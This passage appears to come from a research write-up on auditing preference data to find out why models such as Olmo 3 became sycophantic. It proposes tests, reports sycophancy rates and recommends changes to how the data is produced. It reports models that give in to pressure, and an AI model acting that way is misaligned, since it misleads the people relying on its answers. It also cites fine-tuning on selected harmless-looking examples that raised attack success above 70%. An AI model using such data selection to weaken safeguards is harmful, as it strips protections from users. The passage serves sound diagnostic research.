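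An auditor could try to tell which kind of cause applies as follows, starting with the cheapest test:

1. *Measure the behaviour in the models that wrote the data.* If it is much more common among the writers of preferred responses than among those of rejected ones, a diffuse cause is likely. This requires no training.
2. *Read the top-ranked examples.* If they plainly show the behaviour, as in Olmo 2, a concentrated cause is likely.
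3. *Remove the top-ranked examples and, separately, the same number at random, then retrain.* A concentrated cause should produce a large difference between the two. If there is none, either the cause is diffuse or the ranking is wrong, so the auditor should also check that the method can find harmful examples planted on purpose.
4. *Train on random samples of increasing size.* With a diffuse cause, the behaviour should grow steadily along with whatever else the model learns. In Olmo 3, sycophancy was 14% after 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000.

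Harmless-looking examples at the top of a ranking don't prove that the cause is diffuse. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on 100 selected examples, none openly harmful, let attacks succeed more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Comparing selected and random subsets directly is more informative. Blank and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, using a method designed to pick the 25,000 pairs that would most encourage giving in to pressure. With Olmo 3's training settings, these pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. The method worked on an older preference dataset, so its failure on Olmo 3 is better evidence for a diffuse cause than the failed attempt to remove 60,000 pairs.

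If a few examples cause the behaviour, developers can remove them or correct their labels, but if the cause is spread across many examples, they have to change how they produce the data. Blank and colleagues recommend pairing preferred and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates. Developers could approximate this by having a judge choose among responses from many models. About half of Olmo 3's pairs were already made this way, but training on those pairs alone still raised sycophancy from 12% to 21%, perhaps because the judge tended to prefer responses from larger models.
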